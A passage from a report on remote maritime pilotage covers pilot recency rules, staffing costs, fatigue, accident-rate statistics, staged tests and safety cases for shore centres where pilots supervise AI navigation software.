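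Small lapses can do a lot of damage. During one exercise, Törmä took a phone call with his laptop microphone open to the shared line. The master and the pilot were already dealing with technical faults, and his conversation interrupted them for several minutes. They lost their shared understanding of the situation. Nobody had planned this failure, and a training course probably wouldn't have included it.

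Pilots must also know the AI's typical mistakes. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* expects operators to explain what an automated system cannot do, recognise when to intervene and tell when information is too unreliable to act on. For river pilotage, that would include knowing that a simple prediction continues straight where the river bends. A centre could train pilots on recordings of its own software, mixing bad proposals with good ones so that refusing is not always the right answer. It would have to repeat some of this training after each major update, because the mistakes may change.

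A shore pilot has to hand ships over to colleagues far more often than a boarding pilot does. IMO's *MASS Code* says that remote operators need enough time to understand the situation before they take responsibility for a watch. The Finnish project recommends that only one person speak to the VTS for each leg of the passage, and that any change of speaker be explicit and timed. The outgoing pilot should also pass on information that isn't on the screens, for example that the helmsman is slow or that the master agreed to wait for a tanker.

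### How much recent practice is enough

Some pilotage authorities already require pilots to prove recent work, but the amount varies widely. Under the *Recency Requirement* in the Louisiana Administrative Code, pilots between New Orleans and Baton Rouge must complete 60 transits a year, each of at least 20 miles. In some Atlantic areas of Canada, a rule published by Justice Canada requires four one-way trips every two years, unless there is too little traffic. The yearly rate in Louisiana is thirty times higher. Waters and traffic differ, but regulators probably also set these numbers by judgement.

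Louisiana's rule is especially relevant because its pilots also stand watches ashore in a vessel traffic centre. These watches do not count towards the 60 transits, yet only pilots with recent transits may normally stand them. A pilot who falls short must stop work and complete a river re-orientation programme. After 20 years' service, a pilot's watches do count. This exception may reflect a belief that veterans keep their skills longer, or it may simply make life easier for older pilots.

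Rules for remote operators give more credit for shore work. The MASS Code lets governments accept experience in a remote operations centre in place of sea service when a seafarer renews a certificate. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) does the same. Its separate remote-operator certificate stays valid for people who work 400 hours ashore over at least 50 days in five years and take a refresher course. That minimum averages only ten days a year. The framework is for small unmanned vessels, so it would be a poor model for pilots who may have to guide a tanker.

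### What the remedies cost

A centre could combine several remedies. The costs below are for 60 pilots working 1,600 hours a year, with invented amounts of practice.

| Remedy | Amount | Extra pilots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation between ship and shore | 40 boarded transits per pilot each year | None if the ships need a boarding pilot anyway; up to 4.5 if they could have moved ashore |
| Simulator training | Five eight-hour days per pilot each year | 1.5, plus instructors |
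| Guiding ships by hand from shore | 20 four-hour transits per pilot each year | 2, if pilots normally watch three ships |
| Licences that lapse without boarded work | Three pilots a year each repeat 20 transits with a colleague | 0.3 |

The figure of 4.5 is based on the assumption that a shore transit takes five hours of a pilot's time instead of eight. Guiding a ship by hand takes up a lot of pilot capacity only because the pilot has to give up two other ships for four hours.

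Rotation gives the most realistic practice and often adds no cost, because somebody has to board those ships anyway. Finland has started this way. The three pilots it chose in 2021 to help develop remote pilotage were to keep doing their ordinary work. Simulators are better for rare emergencies, since a pilot can practise a steering failure five times in a morning. But a pilot in a simulator knows that something is about to go wrong, which is rarely true on a quiet watch. The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Continuing Professional Education* requires the Mississippi pilots to take an emergency ship-handling course every five years.

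Guiding a ship from shore without the software's proposals maintains a pilot's judgement and voice communication skills, but not their feel for how a ship handles. The software could still record its proposals without showing them, so that the pilot could compare them with their own decisions afterwards. If a pilot's licence lapses without enough days on board, managers cannot keep cancelling those days whenever the centre is busy, though the rule does not itself build skill.

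Requiring pilots to work aboard ships would exclude those who can no longer climb the ladder. One of Bouyssou Chen's investigators said that remote work could help such pilots in Japan, where many are elderly. These pilots could perhaps practise on ships moving between berths, which they can board by gangway, or a port could adopt something like Louisiana's 20-year exception. Neither option seems enough for someone who has never piloted from a bridge.

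### Keeping enough ships for practice

If each of 60 pilots must complete 40 boarded transits a year, the invented port has to keep 60 × 40 = 2,400 transits out of the shore centre, or 16% of its 14,600 annual transits.

Newcomers need more boarded transits than experienced pilots. If pilots stay for 30 years, two of the 60 retire each year, and if each newcomer spends five years on a limited licence, ten pilots hold one at any time. At 200 boarded transits each a year, those ten need 2,000, and the other 50 pilots need another 2,000, for a total of 4,000, or 27% of the port's transits. The port could still pilot half its traffic from shore, but it would have to leave 2,000 of the easier ships for newcomers to board, and these are the ships best suited to pilotage from a centre.

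The limit becomes much tighter if pilots must practise separately on each stretch of water. Until May 2022, Canada's *Great Lakes Pilotage Regulations* required five one-way trips a year in every area on a pilot's licence. If the invented port had three separate approaches and required every pilot to make 40 transits a year in each, it would need 7,200 boarded transits, or 49% of its traffic, before allowing for newcomers.

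### Monitoring by people who are not pilots

A centre could have people without a pilot's licence watch the ships and call a pilot when needed. Pilots are scarce and expensive, and traffic operators already do similar work. In the Kvitsøy evaluation, they were preferred to pilots for that work. In the Finnish book, Jouni Patrakka of the Finnish vessel traffic service (VTS) warns that a shore pilot who mainly passes on information would duplicate what the VTS already offers.

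In the invented port, with half the transits handled from shore and three ships per person, staffing the three seats takes 16.4 pilots. If monitors filled those seats and one pilot stayed on call in the room, the centre would need 16.4 monitors and 5.5 pilots. This would free about 11 pilots but add 5.5 people to the payroll, so it would save money only if monitors earned much less than pilots.

The main objection is the delay. If a monitor takes 30 seconds to decide to call and 60 seconds to brief the pilot, a ship at 12 knots travels another 556 metres, more than doubling the 525 metres in the earlier takeover example. The monitor also has to recognise the problem, and a ship slightly too far left before a particular bend may look fine to anyone who has not taken ships round it. The gamers who matched navigators in the NTNU experiment did not need this kind of local knowledge.

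Having monitors watch ships and calling in pilots only for emergencies may be illegal where pilotage is compulsory, because a ship watched only by a monitor arguably has no pilot. It would also make the skill problem worse, since pilots would no longer see the ordinary passages that lead up to emergencies. Louisiana, by contrast, requires its pilots to have done recent piloting work even to stand traffic watches.

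Monitors would be useful working alongside a pilot, checking data links and watching for small boats. Letting them watch alone in compulsory pilotage waters would require evidence that they call a pilot early enough, and none seems to exist.

### Shift length and fatigue

There is very little measured evidence on how long a shore pilot can work safely. In the NTNU experiment, 30 minutes of passive monitoring made little difference, but that is only a small part of a watch. The Finnish researchers measured workload with questionnaires and eye tracking, in single exercises rather than whole shifts.

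A 2018 thesis by Pihla Lehto, summarised by Rinkinen, gives the most specific advice on shift length. Lehto recommends shifts of seven to eight hours by day and 10 to 11 at night, including a long break, and considers more than 12 hours too long. The thesis draws on working practices on ships, in traffic centres and in air traffic control, and Rinkinen's summary reports no measurements of fatigue. Rolls-Royce commissioned the thesis for centres supervising autonomous ships, so it applies to pilotage only by analogy.

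Two day shifts of seven and a half hours and a night shift of ten add up to 25 hours, which leaves an hour a day for handovers. If the night pilot takes a two-hour break, another pilot has to cover the seat. The handovers and this break raise the number of pilots needed for one seat from 5.5 to 6.2, not counting cover for breaks on the day shifts.

Short shifts alone would not be enough. The traffic operator who missed the Trinity Bay's alerts was only two hours into a shift. Porathe suggests mixing busy and quiet periods within each shift, so that an operator moves between harbour entrances and open water. A pilotage centre has less open water but could alternate difficult reaches with easy ones. Supervisors should not wait for pilots to ask for relief, because Törmä found them reluctant to admit being overloaded.

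Törmä also asks how decades of this work would affect people, since they would carry a pilot's full responsibility while working at a screen. Rotating between ship and shore would add variety, but mixing the two jobs within a few days could make fatigue worse. A pilot who leaves a ship at four in the morning should not be at a desk at eight. Forty boarded transits, at one a day, would take eight five-day weeks. In a year of 40 working weeks, a pilot could spend one week in five on ships and the rest ashore, and would rarely be away from a bridge for much more than a month.

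## Testing a centre before it takes on more ships

A port with trained pilots and good equipment still has to test whether the whole arrangement is safe, and it needs a standard to test against. The obvious standard is the record of pilots who board, but neither of the figures IMPA gave in the R-Pilot report is a good target for a new centre. IMPA put the record at fewer than one very serious casualty (the loss of a ship, a death or severe environmental damage) per 10 million acts of pilotage, and claimed that pilotage reduces risk by a factor of at least 528.

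### How often piloted ships have accidents

IMPA based the casualty rate on United Nations port-call figures, IMO's accident records and a report by shipowners' insurers, but did not show the calculation. IMPA's *Our Work* now also gives a rate of about 2.4 insurance claims of $5 million or more per 10 million acts of pilotage, based on 13 claims that insurers recorded between 1999 and 2018. This is a different measure from the casualty rate, since a ship can wreck an expensive crane without hurting anyone.

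The newer rate is probably too low. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *Report on P&I claims involving vessels under pilotage 1999-2019* discusses three years with unusually costly claims. It counts six claims above $5 million in 2007, five in 2009 and two in 2013, a total of 13. IMPA may therefore have divided three years of claims by 20 years of pilotage. Other years very likely had claims above $5 million too. In 2003, for example, 21 claims for collisions, groundings and damage from wash cost $88 million, an average of $4.2 million each.

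Smaller claims give a more useful rate. Over the 20 years, the insurers recorded 1,046 claims above $100,000 in which they thought a pilot's error had caused or contributed to the accident. IMPA estimates that there are 2.6 million acts of pilotage a year, so that is about one claim per 50,000 acts. The insurers warn that they may have missed some claims and that choosing which to include was partly subjective.

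About 60% of these claims were for hitting docks, cranes, bridges and other objects, and many of those accidents probably happened at the berth. A centre that leaves berthing to boarding pilots should not get credit for avoiding accidents there. Without the claims for hitting objects, the rate falls to one claim in 125,000 acts of pilotage, which is harder to match.

The centre also needs to know the local incident rate. Maritime Professional's *IMPA Makes the Case Against Competition in Maritime Pilotage* reports IMPA's claim that in one place where pilotage companies compete, the incident rate per port call is 41 times the international average. IMPA campaigns against such competition, so it had a reason to pick an extreme case. But if rates vary even half as much, a centre could have a lower incident rate than the international average and still a higher one than the pilots it replaced.

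### Where the factor of 528 comes from

The consultancy Transportation Economics & Management Systems (TEMS) calculated the figure of 528 for a study of Canadian pilotage, which the Canadian Marine Pilots' Association published and presumably paid for. IMPA's *Maritime Pilots and Pilotage* (2022), a set of seminar slides, contains the calculation.

TEMS started with Denmark's Great Belt, where pilotage is recommended but not compulsory. None of the 1,743 deep-draught ships that took a pilot ran aground. Of the 67 that did not take one, 6.3 ran aground, or 9.4%. (The 6.3 is not a whole number because it comes from adjusting two sets of data to the same length of time.) Because a rate of zero cannot be used as a divisor, TEMS worked out the highest grounding rate for piloted ships that was consistent with the data, which was 0.211%. The slides do not show the next step, but 9.4% divided by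 0.211% is a little over 44, which matches the factor of 44 that TEMS gives for pilots.

The other factor in the 528 is the effect of escort tugs. TEMS compared piloted tanker passages with and without them in Puget Sound, on the Pacific coast of North America. There were an estimated 28 groundings in 20,000 passages without tugs and none in 20,000 with them. TEMS put the reduction at 12 times, and 44 × 12 = 528. In IMPA's *The International Pilot* (2023), TEMS printed the product as 512, apparently by mistake.

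The 528 figure compares ships that have a pilot and tugs with ships that have neither, but IMPA attributes all of it to the pilot's local knowledge and ship-handling. A ship guided from shore could use the same tugs, so only the 44 figure matters when deciding where the pilot should work.

Even the factor of 44 is uncertain, because only 67 ships went without a pilot. Their true grounding rate could have been as low as 3.4%, which would reduce the factor to 16. Ships that decline a recommended pilot may also be badly run in other ways, which would make pilots look more effective than they are. Or their masters may know the channel well, which would make pilots look less effective.

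IMPA later wanted TEMS to check the result against the Istanbul Strait, for which there is far more data. Between 2006 and 2017, about 300,000 ships passed through with a pilot and 287,000 without. The ships without a pilot had accidents 13.5 times as often. The piloted ships were larger and so harder to handle, so TEMS adjusted for size, which raised the factor to 59. Some adjustment is reasonable, but TEMS based this one on 72 accidents, only four of which involved ships longer than 200 metres.

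Pilots clearly prevent a great many accidents. It is believable that they reduce accidents by a factor of between about 13 and 60, but not by "at least" 528. TEMS itself called that figure "assumed" in *Marine Pilotage in Canada* (2022), and IMPA now calls it "illustrative", which is fairer.

None of this compares a pilot on the bridge with a pilot ashore. Suppose boarding pilots cut accidents by a factor of 44 and shore pilots by a factor of 22. Both would prevent more than 95% of accidents, but ships guided from shore would have twice as many as ships with a pilot on board. Shore pilotage could also be safer. The researcher Lahtinen argues that remote piloting could improve safety by removing human factors from pilotage on board, although some of those factors would move ashore with the pilot.

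### Why a small trial proves very little

If the chance of an accident on each transit is p, the chance of completing n transits without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no accident occurs, the usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For 50 transits, roughly the number planned for the Danish trial, the limit is 5.8%. A service averaging one accident in 17 transits would therefore have about a 5% chance of completing the trial without one, and a service averaging one in 100 would have about a 60% chance.

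For larger trials the limit is very close to 3/n, so showing that an accident rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 transits without an accident. Transport Canada's *Pilotage Act Review Final Report* (2018) reports that pilots in Canada complete about 99.9% of their assignments without an incident of any kind, so roughly one assignment in 1,000 has one. The last column of the table shows how long the invented port would need if it guided 20 ships a day from shore.

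| Standard to match | Approximate rate | Transits needed without such an event | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident, Canada | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| Accident with a pilot on board, Istanbul Strait | 1 in 17,000 | 50,000 | 7 years |
| Claim above $100,000 involving pilot error | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 21 years |
| Very serious casualty, according to IMPA | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 4,100 years |

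IMPA estimates that pilots worldwide carried out more than 3.6 million acts of pilotage in 2025. At that rate, thirty million acts would take more than eight years. A single accident during that time would raise the number needed to about 47 million, even if the service was as safe as it should be.

### What a centre can measure instead

A centre can learn more from events that happen often, such as near misses. It could define a near miss as, say, passing within 50 metres of another ship or 20 metres of the channel's edge, and have software count these from the recorded tracks so that pilots don't have to report themselves. If boarding pilots have one near miss per 100 transits, they would have about 20 in 2,000 transits. If shore pilots had 40 in the same number, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. At the same rates, 200 transits would produce about two near misses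 for boarding pilots and four for shore pilots, and chance could easily explain that difference.

Comparing a centre's near misses with those of boarding pilots is fair only if both handle similar ships in similar weather. A centre that takes the easier ships should have fewer near misses, so matching the boarding pilots would suggest that it is less safe.

The centre can also measure how far the ship strayed from its planned track on every transit, so differences appear quickly. However, a pilot may leave the track for a good reason, such as giving a tanker more room, and the Trinity Bay ran aground while following its planned route. The centre should therefore measure the ship's distance from the nearest danger as well.

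The centre should record how much room was left after the ship responded to each intervention. If a pilot corrects a drift with 400 metres to spare in January but only 150 metres in June, something is getting worse, even if there has been no accident.

The centre has to stage rare emergencies to test how pilots respond. In approval mode, it could insert an unsafe proposal among the real ones and block it from reaching the ship even if the pilot accepts it. It should do this only on a wide, straight reach, where a moment's distraction is harmless. It should stage steering failures and lost links in the simulator, in the middle of long and otherwise uneventful sessions. Pilots should know that the centre runs these tests, but not when.

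If pilots deal correctly with 60 staged emergencies out of 60, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is about 5%. With 300 out of 300, it is about 1%. The tests should cover many pilots, and some should take place at four in the morning, because 60 successes by the best pilot on the day shift would be weak evidence about other pilots or the night shift.

Nobody knows how to convert these measurements into an accident rate. A centre could have very few near misses and still misdirect every ship on the river after a faulty software update. The measurements can show, before anyone gets hurt, that a centre is less safe than pilots who board the ships, but good results cannot prove that it is equally safe.

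### Four stages, and when to go back

No trial can settle in advance whether a centre is ready for more ships, so a centre should take on responsibility gradually. The numbers in this table are invented, and a regulator would have to set its own.

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | What sends the centre back |
|---|---|---|
| The AI runs silently while a boarding pilot guides the ship | 1,000 transits across all seasons, with no dangerous proposal in the last 300 | A dangerous proposal restarts the count of 300 once the fault is fixed |
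| A shore pilot advises, with a boarding pilot on the bridge | 300 transits in which the boarding pilot never had to correct unsafe advice, and 60 staged emergencies handled in time | The shore pilot passes on a dangerous AI proposal: back to silent running |
| A shore pilot guides one ship, in easy conditions, with no pilot on board | 1,000 transits with no sign of more near misses than boarding pilots have with similar ships | The master has to overrule the pilot to avoid an accident, or a ship loses contact and cannot reach its waiting place: back to having a pilot on board |
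| Two ships per pilot, or harder waters | The same results as with one ship in easy conditions, for each change separately | A ship in danger has to wait because the pilot is busy with another: back to one ship per pilot |

During silent running, the software records what it would have proposed, and experienced pilots review where this differs from what the boarding pilot did. The review cannot show what would have happened if the ship had followed the software. If the boarding pilot slows down two minutes before the software would have, for example, the later slowdown is never tested. The centre therefore needs to replay the transit in a simulator using the software's choices. It should also replay its recorded transits this way after every major update, before the new version is used with any ship.

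A boarding pilot acting as a safeguard can hide problems. The crew may turn to that pilot whenever the shore pilot's order is unclear, and the boarding pilot may clear up a misunderstanding before anyone ashore notices it. The centre should count these small interventions too.

At four transits a day, 1,000 transits with no pilot on board take about eight months. That may seem slow to a company that has already paid for the control room. Massterly got approval for each operator to handle a second ship about three months after approval for the first, but the second approval was largely for an engineer's work on crewed ships.

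If the centre changes two things at once, such as adding a second ship and a difficult bend, nobody can tell which caused a bad result. The last stage therefore makes each change in a separate step.

Someone other than the centre's manager should decide when to go back, because going back is expensive. The decision should depend on what happened to the ship rather than on how many reports the pilots filed, because pilots would otherwise soon learn that an honest report could close the service.

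A port also needs enough pilots to go back. If the invented port has moved half its transits ashore with three ships per pilot, it may employ only 53 pilots. It would need 73 to put a pilot back on every ship, plus any staff in the control room. A port that cuts its pilots as soon as it reaches the last stage can no longer go back, even if its rules require it to. It should keep the extra pilots until the centre has worked at the new level for a year or more, so the savings would come much later than the introduction of the technology.

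### A safety case for one claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones that can be tested, and states its assumptions. A regulator can then dispute a particular step instead of having to accept or reject the whole system.

Developers who want to join the R-Pilot trials already have to argue in this way. IMPA's *R-Pilot Guidance to proponents on preparing for the technology readiness assessment* (2025) lists 55 claims about a pilot's work, with columns for the argument, evidence and assumptions. One claim is that the pilot can check that the crew have carried out helm, engine and thruster orders correctly. None of the 55 is about AI, so a command centre would have to add its own claims about it.

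One claim to test is that a shore pilot can stop an unsafe AI instruction in time. Suppose the software advises the 220-metre container ship directly, and the ship is heading towards the bank at 12 knots because of the software's latest instruction. The pilot is supervising only this ship.

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot recognises that the instruction is unsafe | Staged tests using real mistakes from the silent stage | Pilots miss the mistakes that look most reasonable |
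| Enough room is left | The slowest takeovers, plus the room the ship needs to turn or stop | The alert sounds too close to the bank |
| The crew follow the pilot and not the screen | Recorded read-backs and rudder movements, including tests on the backup voice line | A crew carries on with the software's instruction |
| The ship can still reach safe water | Simulator runs for this type of ship in strong wind and current | By the time of the alert, no safe manoeuvre remains |

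In a slow takeover like the one described earlier, the ship travels about 670 metres before the pilot's order has any effect. If it then needs 300 metres to turn away, the alert has to sound at least 970 metres from danger, so an alert at 1,000 metres leaves a margin of only about 30 metres.

If the same pilot is responsible for three ships and is busy with another one for 90 seconds when the alert sounds, the container ship travels a further 560 metres and needs 1,530 metres in all. The alert, pilot and ship are the same, but they no longer support the claim. A safety case therefore has to state the use it covers, and a centre cannot reuse a single-ship safety case when it adds a second ship.

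The evidence on recognising mistakes is the hardest to get. If pilots stop 58 of 60 staged unsafe instructions in time, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is still about 10%. If the software gives an unsafe instruction once in 1,000 transits and pilots miss one in ten, one gets through every 10,000 transits, or about every 16 months at 20 shore transits a day. Many of those would end harmlessly, but the centre would be relying on luck or on the master to prevent an accident.

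This multiplication also assumes that pilots are equally likely to catch every mistake. The software's worst mistakes may be the most convincing, such as a speed that would be right without a crosswind. Staged tests with obviously absurd instructions would overstate how often pilots catch the software's mistakes.

A centre that wants approval will look for evidence in its own favour. The regulator should therefore pay independent reviewers, preferably including a pilot from another port, to try to refute the centre's case for taking on more ships.

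### Finding the hazards

A safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of. In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), Neurohr, Saager and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose a shared database of technical and human hazards for a typical remote operations centre. They point out that assessors now treat a centre as part of each ship it controls, so they repeat much of the same work for each new pairing of ship and centre. With the database, assessors could reuse that work and concentrate on what is new.

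They also compare methods for finding hazards to put in it. Failure mode and effects analysis examines how each part of a system could fail and what would follow, so it would find a dead radio or a frozen display. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines the commands that pass between people and machines, and how each could be unsafe even if nothing is broken. For example, an order to slow down could be missing, wrong, or 30 seconds late. STPA seems the better place to start for the claim about stopping an instruction.

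Neurohr and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which STPA was the only method applied explicitly to communication between a ship and its centre. They also borrow from car safety standards, which distinguish harm caused by a fault from harm caused by a system that works exactly as designed, such as one that predicts a straight path where the river bends.

The database is still a concept, and it would help a pilotage centre less than a centre for ships on the open sea. Displays, links and handovers are similar everywhere, so a common list could cover their hazards, but each port's pilots would have to add local hazards, such as the eddy below a particular bridge. A centre that adopted another port's safety case unchanged would miss its own local hazards, which are the reason it needs pilots.

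Researchers at the University of York are instead mapping how pilotage works today. Preston reports that the team analysed official documents, talked to pilots and visited a training school with scale-model ships. They found that the exchange between master and pilot depends on things that are easy to leave out of a specification, including where the pilot boards, the shipping company's own procedures and whether the two share a language. Commercial pressure, fatigue and the fact that pilots usually work alone also affect the result.

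Such a map would show someone writing a safety case what a shore centre might unintentionally disrupt. For example, if a boarding pilot gets a first impression of the ship and crew on the walk to the bridge, the centre needs another way to get one. The York team plan to study accident reports next, to see how problems in different parts of the system combine. IMPA, which is working with them, expected the findings later in 2026.

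### What R-Pilot plans to test

The York work is the first phase of R-Pilot, and the assessment of the Danish and Norwegian systems was the second. Three phases of trials should follow, mainly in Canada. In November 2024 the organisers expected to hold them over the next two years, according to MarineLink's *IMPA to Test Remote Pilotage Solutions* (2024). They then found no system good enough to use. IMPA's *Request for Information (RFI) International Study on Remote Pilotage* (2025), the second call for systems, schedules the trials to start in late 2027 or early 2028 and continue until 2029 or 2030.

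The trials begin ashore with simulated data, then move to a Canadian Coast Guard ship, which can sail in compulsory pilotage waters without a pilot. The final trials use two commercial ships, one with a Canadian crew and one with an international crew. Using both crews is sensible because language and unfamiliar habits are among the main worries about guiding a ship by voice.

IMPA wants systems that make navigation at least as safe as it is now, but its specification gives no accident rate or other number for judging this. Developers must have a system ready to demonstrate in realistic conditions, or a timetable for having one ready, and they pay most of their own costs. Only three companies applied the first time, and these requirements may again discourage others.

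Proposals were due by 30 April 2026. IMPA's *Remote Pilotage Study* page listed no outcome in May, and none seems to have become public since. It is therefore unclear whether the study has a system to test, which it needs to start in 2027.

A licensed pilot will stay on board the commercial ships throughout, as the law requires. R-Pilot will therefore end at the stage where a shore pilot advises while a boarding pilot stands by. Its plans do not include a shore pilot who supervises AI or looks after several ships. Even if R-Pilot goes to plan, a port that wants to try either in 2030 will have to produce the evidence itself.
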